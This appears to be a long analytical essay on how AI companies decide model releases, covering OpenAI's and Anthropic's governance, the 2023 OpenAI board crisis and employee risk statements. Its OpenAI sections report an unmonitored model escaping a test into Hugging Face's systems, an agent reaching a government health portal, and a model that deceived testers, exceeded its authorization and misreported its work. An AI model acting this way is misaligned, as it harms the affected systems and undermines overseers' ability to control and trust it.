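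The chief executive's freedom to reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice is controversial. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), a panel of seven outside experts graded nine AI companies and recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group. If a release then needed the consent of both the group and the chief executive, either could block it. But OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, so the chief executive could still replace them. Removing the override would achieve more if he also lost that power.

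On paper, the board's committee already has more power than the index recommends for the advisory group. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would belong to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company and could halt a release even if the model met every threshold for release in the framework. The committee can therefore accept less risk than the executives do. On safety questions, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

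But the committee can only stop what it knows about, and it relies on executives for most of its information. The agreements could also change. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price, one observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify them.

### What changed at OpenAI in summer 2026

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

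The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Both describe senior staff who each handle one kind of danger, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether these people still form a team. Constantin thought the loss was that no single team saw all the dangers together any more. That could matter for a danger that crosses subjects, such as a model that is good at both hacking and improving itself, since each specialist might judge their own part acceptable. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the specialists' findings, but this relies more on a few people at the top and gives an outsider fewer places to look for a dissenting overall assessment.

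On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and one of its unreleased models had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI paused training for about two weeks and now requires a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power.

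The escaped model did its damage before anyone had to decide whether to release it. In an accident like this, whoever approves a training run or test and decides how closely to watch it makes the important judgment. That person may be several levels below the chief executive. The Future of Life Institute had already urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before many of its staff start using a model.

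OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the rewrite. Anyone assessing that decision would want to know who concluded that the danger was under control and whether they applied the old rules or new ones.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

The next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October and would have powered ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it, and OpenAI confirmed this. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, wrote that the model had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and had sometimes misreported its own work. Jain said it was less lazy than the earlier model but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". She also criticised how it reported its work to users.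 OpenAI planned to put the effort into making its next models safer.

OpenAI did not say who made the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the choice to the company as a whole, and Jain explained the grounds without claiming the decision as hers. Under the 2025 framework it would normally belong to Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate. But the public facts fit several different stories:

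- Jain's staff advised against the release, and Altman agreed.
- The Safety Advisory Group was willing to release the model, and Altman was not.
- The board's committee stopped it. Paul Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improves, had joined that committee less than three weeks earlier.
- Product managers did not want it either, because customers have little use for a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes what it did.

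The decision shows that bad safety test results can stop a planned release at OpenAI, even when this is a setback for the company, which was about to hold its annual developer conference. This is some evidence that the tests are not only for show.

The episode is much weaker evidence that safety staff prevail when executives disagree with them, because nobody reported a disagreement. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons for caution that month. It was dealing with the Hugging Face breach and with an agent that had gained access to an Australian government health portal in June, and earlier in September Altman had joined Dario Amodei in calling for slower development across the industry. Even a safety team with no real power might have got the same result.

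Jain's explanation also doesn't show how dangerous anyone at OpenAI thought the model was. "The bar" is a standard of acceptable behaviour, so the model's failure to meet it is better evidence of the company's risk tolerance than of how likely anyone thought a catastrophe was. The faults she described could become catastrophic in a much more capable system, but someone who thought this model was almost harmless could still have refused to release it.

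### Anthropic's two deciders

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy serves the same purpose as OpenAI's framework. It gives one member of staff, the responsible scaling officer, the job of making sure the company follows it. Under the May 2025 version, staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards and collected comments from colleagues. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decided together whether the safeguards were good enough and whether to release the model. If they chose to release it, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust beforehand, but did not need their consent. The board's approval was needed only for changes to the policy, and the board had to consult the Trust first.

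Two people who can each veto a release should make fewer reckless decisions than one, provided their errors are reasonably independent. That independence is doubtful at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, who became responsible scaling officer in 2024, cofounded the company with Amodei, as did his predecessor, Sam McCandlish. People who left the same employer for the same reasons and have worked together ever since are likely to share blind spots. But Kaplan is better placed to use a veto than an ordinary safety manager, because a founder with his own fortune and a vote in the company's control is harder to push aside.

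Anthropic has since replaced that policy with version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute criticised for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. The index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases citing what competitors might do. These changes affect who decides as well as how cautious the companies are. Under a firm rule, the test results determine whether a company pauses. If the rule also depends on competitors' behaviour, executives have to judge that behaviour and so regain control of the decision.

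### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so whoever chooses the directors has indirect power over releases. Anthropic divided the power to choose directors among several classes of stock when it offered shares to the public.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
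| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for directors the Trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

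The Trust is supposed to be independent, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how its power over the board grew in stages. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) listed the four trustees in October, with a fifth seat empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to head the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them became known for work in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If so, the trustees would have to rely on others to estimate how dangerous a model is, and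 most of the people who know enough to do that are Anthropic employees.

The Trust cannot veto a release directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in the filing, Anthropic expressly denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade or replace the directors they had chosen, and the board would then have to instruct or dismiss Amodei. Because this could take weeks and a release takes a day, the process is more practical for changing the company's general direction than for stopping a particular model.

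The Trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), described the board on 7 October, before the share sale. The Trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of the four had been empty since a resignation in May. The Trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors, and the other three were Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, he could have decided the vote in favor of release. In its prospectus Anthropic promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means a majority of seats and not necessarily of sitting directors.

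The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Trust fills both their board seats. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also reported that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. Stock exchange rules would normally require that committee to be independent of management, but they exempt companies in which one party controls the board, as the Trust does here.

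### The founders, the employees and the Trust

The founders' single share outvotes every other shareholder on general matters. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, pointed out that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast it, so any four can control the result. On a yes-or-no question, the result therefore depends on the judgment of the founder in the middle. If no majority of founders agrees, for example because someone abstains, the share follows the split among Class A votes, which is the only case where the public decides.

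The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly a tenth of the company between them, judging from Lichtenberg's figures. They have pledged to give most of this away. Their control will survive the giveaway because the Class F share has no economic value and new stock cannot dilute it. Their control lapses if the number of founders in the founders' company, originally seven, stays below three for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust should gain influence as founders leave.

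The founders can't outvote the Trust on directors, though, because their share has no vote on the seats the Trust fills. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, presumably by changing or ending its powers rather than by winning an election against it. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' stock as a tie-breaking vote on some corporate issues.

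An arrangement like this gives employees a formal say that they lack at most companies. If the founders wanted to release a model and the Trust's directors blocked it, employees could in principle decide the outcome by backing the founders or refusing to. How much power this gives them depends on the size of the majority required and on who can vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found a rule that takes this voting stock away from anyone who joins a competitor. An engineer who moved to a rival because she thought it safer would lose her vote, so the electorate would lean towards people who were content to stay.

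Before the share sale, outside investors had a similar power. Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of them could terminate the Trust. loops found no such provision in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and assumed it was in the agreement governing the Trust, which Anthropic had not yet published but has since filed with its prospectus. Both before and after the sale, then, people with a stake in the company could remove the Trust, which is meant to be independent of such interests. The Trust's judgment is therefore final only as long as those people choose not to overrule it. Their power may be reasonable, since trustees can also make bad decisions and nobody elects them.

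### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta have published less about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, plans for dangerous models go to "appropriate" governance bodies, with a few named as examples, including an AGI Safety Council. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which of these bodies could halt a release without executives' agreement. It recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer and establish clear decision-making authority.

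Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams assess the risk that remains after safeguards, with help from other reviewers when necessary. A leadership team then approves the model, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. The framework doesn't list the team's members or explain what happens if they disagree.

| Framework | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
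|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff who write and review the reports | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The board |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff who test the model | One or more governance bodies | Not specified |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research and product teams, other reviewers | A leadership team | Not specified |

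Even where the last column is blank, someone could still overrule a release. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so he can choose its whole board. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes. Anthropic's founders are in a weaker position than Zuckerberg because there are seven of them and they can't choose most of the company's directors by themselves.

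Outsiders are the last to learn of a release decision, and they usually learn only the result. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish information about their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but not whether their advisers recommended the release or how the decision-makers were divided.

### Influence without a vote

Amazon and Google have no general vote at Anthropic, and buyers of Class A shares can vote but cannot change the result. Amazon and Google can still affect a release through money. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, while some of Amazon's depends on computing capacity. Broadcom, which supplies chips, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash rent. These companies supply, invest in and lend to Anthropic.

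A revenue target can affect a model's release even if nobody at Google mentions the model. Suppose Anthropic is slightly short of a target near the deadline, and a new model would bring in the missing revenue. Delaying the model for two more months of safety tests could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in funding as well as the lost sales. An executive deciding whether to release it would feel pressure to avoid that loss. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell when this pressure is strongest.

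Anthropic can probably resist financial pressure from investors, at least for now. According to Mowshowitz, it has $131 billion on hand, more than four times the amount Google can attach conditions to. But he also estimates that it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, which it can pay for only by raising or earning far more. Investors who cannot vote can still refuse to fund the next round, and public shareholders can sell. Much of the staff's wealth is in the same shares, so a falling price would hurt employees too.

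A government can order a model suspended even if everyone with authority inside the company approved its release. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and that the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security.

### Is the deciding judgment the company's judgment?

One view is that a company's judgment of a risk is the judgment of the person with the final say. The main argument for this is that it predicts what the company will do. If every tester at OpenAI considered a model too dangerous but Altman did not, and the board did not intervene, OpenAI would release it. A forecaster would learn more from Altman's opinion than from a survey of the whole staff. This view also places responsibility on someone who could have acted differently, and it fits the structural account of group belief, in which a company's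 beliefs are the states that guide its actions.

But a decision is weak evidence of how great the danger is. Suppose Tarn's chief executive weighs benefit against catastrophe as Ana does, and releases a model. If she believes that holding back is safe, the release implies that she puts the chance of catastrophe below 10%. If she believes that rivals will create a 20% chance of catastrophe whatever Tarn does, her limit is 28%. An outsider who knows neither her values nor her opinion of her rivals can't tell from the release whether she puts the chance at 1% or 25%. A refusal is just as ambiguous, as it was with GPT-6.1 Astra.

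It is also hard to say whose judgment is final. At OpenAI, Altman decides, but the board can reverse him. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide, the board can overrule them, the Trust can replace most of the board, and the founders and employees may be able to overrule the Trust. The people at the end of this chain may never have read a test report, and it would be odd to attribute their view of a model to Anthropic if they don't have one. In an ordinary release, the deciding judgment belongs to the highest person who considers the question, and everyone above only limits what that person can do.

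Outsiders can't easily tell how much these bodies limit executives' control over releases, because an unused power looks the same whether it is strong or weak. If Anthropic's Trust never removes a director, the trustees may agree with every release, or they may disagree but expect to lose a fight, as OpenAI's directors did after dismissing Altman in 2023. The Trust may also be so strong that executives never propose anything it would oppose. Similarly, if OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive agreed on nineteen releases out of twenty, only the twentieth would show whether the group's advice was binding.

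The judgment of whoever decides on a release is the one that matters for predicting what a company will do next. It is a poor substitute for the company's best estimate of the danger, which may be in a report the chief executive read and overruled. It is accurate to say that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but saying that OpenAI believed the model was dangerous attributes to it a belief that nobody at the company stated. An outsider could check that claim only by seeing what the testers, the Safety Advisory Group and Altman each wrote before the decision.

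## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Most of what the participants have since said under oath is about honesty and management, although many observers saw a fight between directors who feared AI and a company that did not.

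### The board and its duty

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. When it announced Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) said the board's fundamental responsibility was to advance the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people can. The mission came before investors' profits, and the independent directors owned no shares.

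The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever ran the company, Brockman as president and Sutskever as chief scientist. Brockman also chaired the board. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University.

Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove any other director in writing, without a meeting or advance warning. Three directors resigned earlier in 2023, shrinking the board from nine to six and the number of votes needed to remove Altman from five to four. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had considered proposing the removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The resignations gave him that majority without anyone having to change their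 mind about Altman.

### Five days in November

On 16 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) cites this document from the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit purpose. The directors announced the dismissal on 17 November. They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but they gave no examples. Brockman was removed as chair and was supposed to stay on as president, but he quit within hours. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports of three more departures that day, including Jakub Pachocki, then director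 of research.

Over the weekend, executives and investors tried to arrange Altman's return. Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. He did not know which side had suggested the merger. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

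On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, which had pledged up to $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its hardware, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed it in full. Nearly 500 people had signed when the letter became public, and 738 had done so by 5:10 p.m. Eastern time, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).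 Other counts range from 745 to just over 750. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote on X that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The remaining three directors also faced pressure from investors. Thrive Capital led an effort to bring Altman back, other venture capitalists looked into suing, and Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on Shear to quit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said he would support Altman wherever he worked. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, relayed Toner's claim that a lawyer for OpenAI had tried to intimidate her by saying that the dismissal might bring down the company and that she would breach her legal duties as a director unless she resigned immediately.

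The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and accepted an investigation into his conduct, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, joined as chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Taylor (2023) wrote in his first statement that he intended to step away once the transition was complete, but he was still chair in May 2026.

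### Was it about safety?

The idea that the directors acted out of fear of AI spread early. Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported anonymous claims that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed over how quickly to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, had already told staff in a memo on 18 November that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Shear also denied that the board had acted because of a specific disagreement over safety. Neither man took part in the decision, so their denials are secondhand.

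Toner's denial is better evidence because she signed the dismissal. She told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the issue was trust, not AI safety, and she wrote on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". By then investors were accusing the directors of putting ideology before the company, so Toner had a reason to play down any fear of AI. But she gave much the same account under oath in 2026, testifying that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

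The fullest statement of the case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever prepared for the three independent directors. He discussed it in a deposition on 1 October 2025. On its first page, he had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He believed the directors should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

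Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people involved, and when a lawyer asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He added that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo is therefore weaker evidence of what Altman did, but it is still good evidence of why the directors acted, since they acted on what they believed at the time.

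One of Sutskever's accusations directly involved safety. He wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, one of OpenAI's senior lawyers, thought the GPT-4 Turbo model needed review by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Under oath, Sutskever could not say whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, described Murati's testimony that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip the review, and that he was not telling the truth.

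There were similar complaints about what the board was told. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of that launch, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about it. She objected to a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis later worked for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but Toner's account is similar. Other complaints had little to do with safety. Toner objected that Altman had not told the board about his ownership of OpenAI's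 startup fund, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related".

The two explanations overlap, because lying about a safety review is being dishonest about safety. But a director could object to such a lie without thinking the model is dangerous. Suppose one director puts the chance that it causes a catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 5%. Both need accurate reports to check their estimates, and both could conclude that they can't supervise a chief executive whose reports they don't trust. If both voted to dismiss him, their votes would not show which of them was worried about the model.

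Still, a director who expects AGI to be extremely powerful has more reason to demand honesty from whoever controls it. During the negotiations Murati texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". The wording was hers, but it suggests that some directors cared about his honesty partly because of what he was building. At the trial Sutskever also raised a safety concern, which *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) summarised as Altman's behaviour not being conducive to a safe environment for developing AI.

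### Altman's side and the outside review

Altman testified in May 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" but that he "was not trying to deceive the board", and said he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026), and complained that the directors had offered little justification beyond saying he lacked candour. Murati's testimony partly supports him. She said that he had at times been deceptive, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller explanation.

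Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. According to the company's summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

This matches Toner's account of the motive, but it doesn't settle whether Altman was honest. Conduct may justify a dismissal without requiring one. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot see which accusations the lawyers examined or believed. Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, though Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

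The trial also did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported. Even a verdict on the merits would have been about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. The trial is valuable because people who had described the crisis anonymously or not at all had to describe it under oath.

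### Whose judgment was OpenAI's

For five days, OpenAI had no single position on whether Altman should lead it. The table shows where four possible sources of "the company's" judgment stood.

| Day | Formal authority | Staff | Money and computing power | Official spokespeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Four directors remove Altman | No count, but senior staff resign | Investors get little or no warning | The board announces the removal |
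| Weekend, 18–19 November | The board keeps him out | Hundreds support him online | Investors seek his return and Microsoft offers him a job | The board defends the removal, but its interim chief executive disagrees |
| Monday 20 November | Three directors hold out, Sutskever changes sides | 747 of 770 want him back | Microsoft backs him and other investors consider suing | Shear promises to investigate the removal |
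| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to his return | Still behind him | Still behind him | OpenAI announces the deal |

On Friday a reader of OpenAI's website would have learned that the company had lost confidence in Altman. This was true in the sense that the board had formal authority to speak for the company, but it spoke before most of the company knew there was anything to discuss. By Sunday even the people authorised to speak for OpenAI disagreed. The board issued a statement that its decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Murati, still interim chief executive, told Nadella that she was not putting her name on it, apparently referring to this statement.

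The conflict was greatest on Monday. Under a summative account of group belief, OpenAI's view would have been that of the 97% of staff who wanted Altman back, while under an account based on its procedures, it would have been that of three directors. Shear owed his position to those directors, yet PYMNTS reported that he planned to investigate how they had removed Altman, a process he said had "seriously damaged our trust".

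Microsoft had no vote on the board, and Nadella testified in 2026 that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. He described Microsoft's role as stabilising OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff if necessary. A lawyer for Musk told reporters that Nadella had been instrumental in bringing Altman back and choosing the new board. Nadella could have had this effect without making any demand. His offer to hire OpenAI's employees meant they could leave without losing their pay, colleagues or chief executive, which made their threat to quit far more credible. Without the offer, the directors might have waited to see how many people would really quit. According to The Irish Times, they were prepared to do so even on Monday.

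Only the board could reinstate Altman, so the directors' formal power still let them bargain over the terms of his return. That helps explain why he came back without a board seat and why D'Angelo kept his.

### A worried board and an unworried company

Some evidence supports the common reading. Khosla accused the directors of following a "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and includes many people who fear advanced AI. Toner had ties to the movement. Most of the directors were apparently open to putting Anthropic's leaders in charge, and Shear, whom they chose to replace Murati, had publicly called two months earlier for AI development to slow down.

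Toner also told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This makes sense if the mission is to make AGI safe for everyone and the company has become an obstacle. Sutskever, who had also voted to remove Altman, disagreed. He remembered her saying it even more directly, and testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at that point was "definitely" no.

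The other half of the reading, that the company was unworried, has less support. Altman had signed the statement about the risk of extinction from AI six months before the board dismissed him. All but 23 employees signed the staff letter, so any safety group with more than 23 members must have included at least one signatory. None of the four directors who dismissed Altman has said they did so to stop a particular model or because he thought a catastrophe was less likely than they did.

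Sutskever is the clearest counterexample. He signed the document that removed Altman on Thursday and the letter demanding Altman's return on Monday. Nothing in his testimony suggests that his estimate of the danger from AI changed in those four days. He said he changed sides to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati had the same fear that weekend, and testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

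Four directors no longer trusted Altman, and some of them probably cared more about this because of what AGI might do. Nearly everyone else cared more about keeping the company together. The crisis is therefore hard to describe as a contest between people with high and low estimates of AI risk.

### What 747 signatures can show

The signatories criticised the directors' competence, the way they had dismissed Altman and their failure to provide written evidence. They mentioned AI safety once, to say that OpenAI's work on it shaped global norms. They did not write that the danger from AI was low, or even that Altman had been candid.

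Employees had several reasons to sign that had nothing to do with AI risk. Thrive was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale might have collapsed if Altman stayed away. Many employees liked him or admired what he had built. Others may have been afraid to be seen refusing. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman, and The Irish Times reported that staff had put Sutskever under growing pressure to change sides. It was also easier to sign after 700 colleagues had than to sign first, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of what employees thought than the early ones.

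The signatories also lacked the directors' evidence, since the directors did not give staff Sutskever's memo. Murati knew much of what was in it, and Toner complained that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the dismissal. An employee who would have agreed with the directors after reading the memo could therefore have signed against them.

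Even an employee who feared AI and distrusted Altman could have had a good reason to sign the letter. After Microsoft's offer, keeping Altman out of OpenAI would no longer have stopped him from building AGI. He and much of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft, a much larger company with no nonprofit board above it. So the letter can't show how dangerous employees thought AI was. At most, it suggests that few of them thought Altman's return would add enough danger to outweigh what they stood to lose by not signing.

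A hypothetical example shows how little a signature reveals about an employee's view of AI risk. Suppose a third of the 770 employees were very worried about AI, and that 95% of them signed, compared with 98% of everyone else. In total, 97% would have signed, which was the actual figure. Knowing that an employee had signed would lower the chance that she was very worried only from 33.3% to 32.6%. Of the 23 who did not sign, 13 would be very worried. Under these assumptions, an outsider would learn more about employees' views of risk by asking a few of those 23 why they had refused than by counting the 747 signatures.

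### If the dispute was mainly about honesty

The most obvious lesson of the crisis, whatever the directors' motives were, is that the right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power if the staff will follow him to another employer and the company's main supplier of computing power will pay them. This applies equally to a board that objects to a dangerous model, including OpenAI's current board, which has since gained a committee with the power to halt releases.

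The directors also needed to persuade people but did little to prepare. They had a long memo of accusations, but published one vague sentence and asked 770 employees to take the rest on trust. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, and that the directors had rushed the process out of inexperience. Toner thought Murati could have given the decision legitimacy but was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner's criticism may be fair, but a board that depends on one executive's support should make sure it has that support before acting.

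A dispute about a chief executive's honesty also affects how much outsiders can infer from a board's silence. If directors hear about a safety review only from the chief executive and he misleads them, their silence may simply reflect his judgment, so it isn't independent evidence that the model is safe. Murati's testimony about the Deployment Safety Board therefore matters even if nobody at OpenAI thought GPT-4 Turbo could cause a catastrophe.

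The crisis gives weaker support to other popular lessons. In 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in the Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They may well be right, and the crisis shows how strong those incentives can be. But loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's secrecy and fear that OpenAI would collapse also added to the pressure to reinstate him, so we can't tell from the crisis whether profit incentives alone would have been enough.

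The crisis also can't show that a board would lose if it tried to stop a dangerous release, because the 2023 directors did not try to stop one. A board that did might fare better. It could point to test results that many employees had already seen, its own safety researchers might support it publicly, and it would be asking staff to accept a delay rather than the loss of their chief executive. But employees would still own shares, and rivals would still be eager to hire them.

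## What employees of AI companies say about the risk

The 747 signatures at OpenAI in 2023 were about who should run the company. In 2026 employees had several chances to give their views on AI itself. More than a thousand signed a public statement in July, Anthropic polled its staff in August, and in November a reporter described the fears of insiders at two companies. None of these sources gives the probability that ordinary employees assign to a catastrophe, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

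### A statement with more than a thousand signers

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a short statement by employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. The signers wrote that these companies may be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI's abilities would then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They added that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone. Their one request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

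Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, explained that the staff wanted the option to slow down later if the technology got ahead of the people building it. They were not asking anyone to stop, and they left open what would trigger a slowdown and who would enforce it.

Employees had to confirm a work email address or send proof of employment, such as a photo of a staff badge, in order to sign, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). These checks established where signers worked but not how much they knew about AI risk. The signers included chief scientists and heads of safety, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

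The statement had 1,134 signers on 28 July, the day it became public, and 1,171 a day later. The fullest breakdown comes from *Pacing the Frontier* by akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub who copied the list on the first day. Of the signers then, 867 gave their names and 267, or 24%, signed anonymously.

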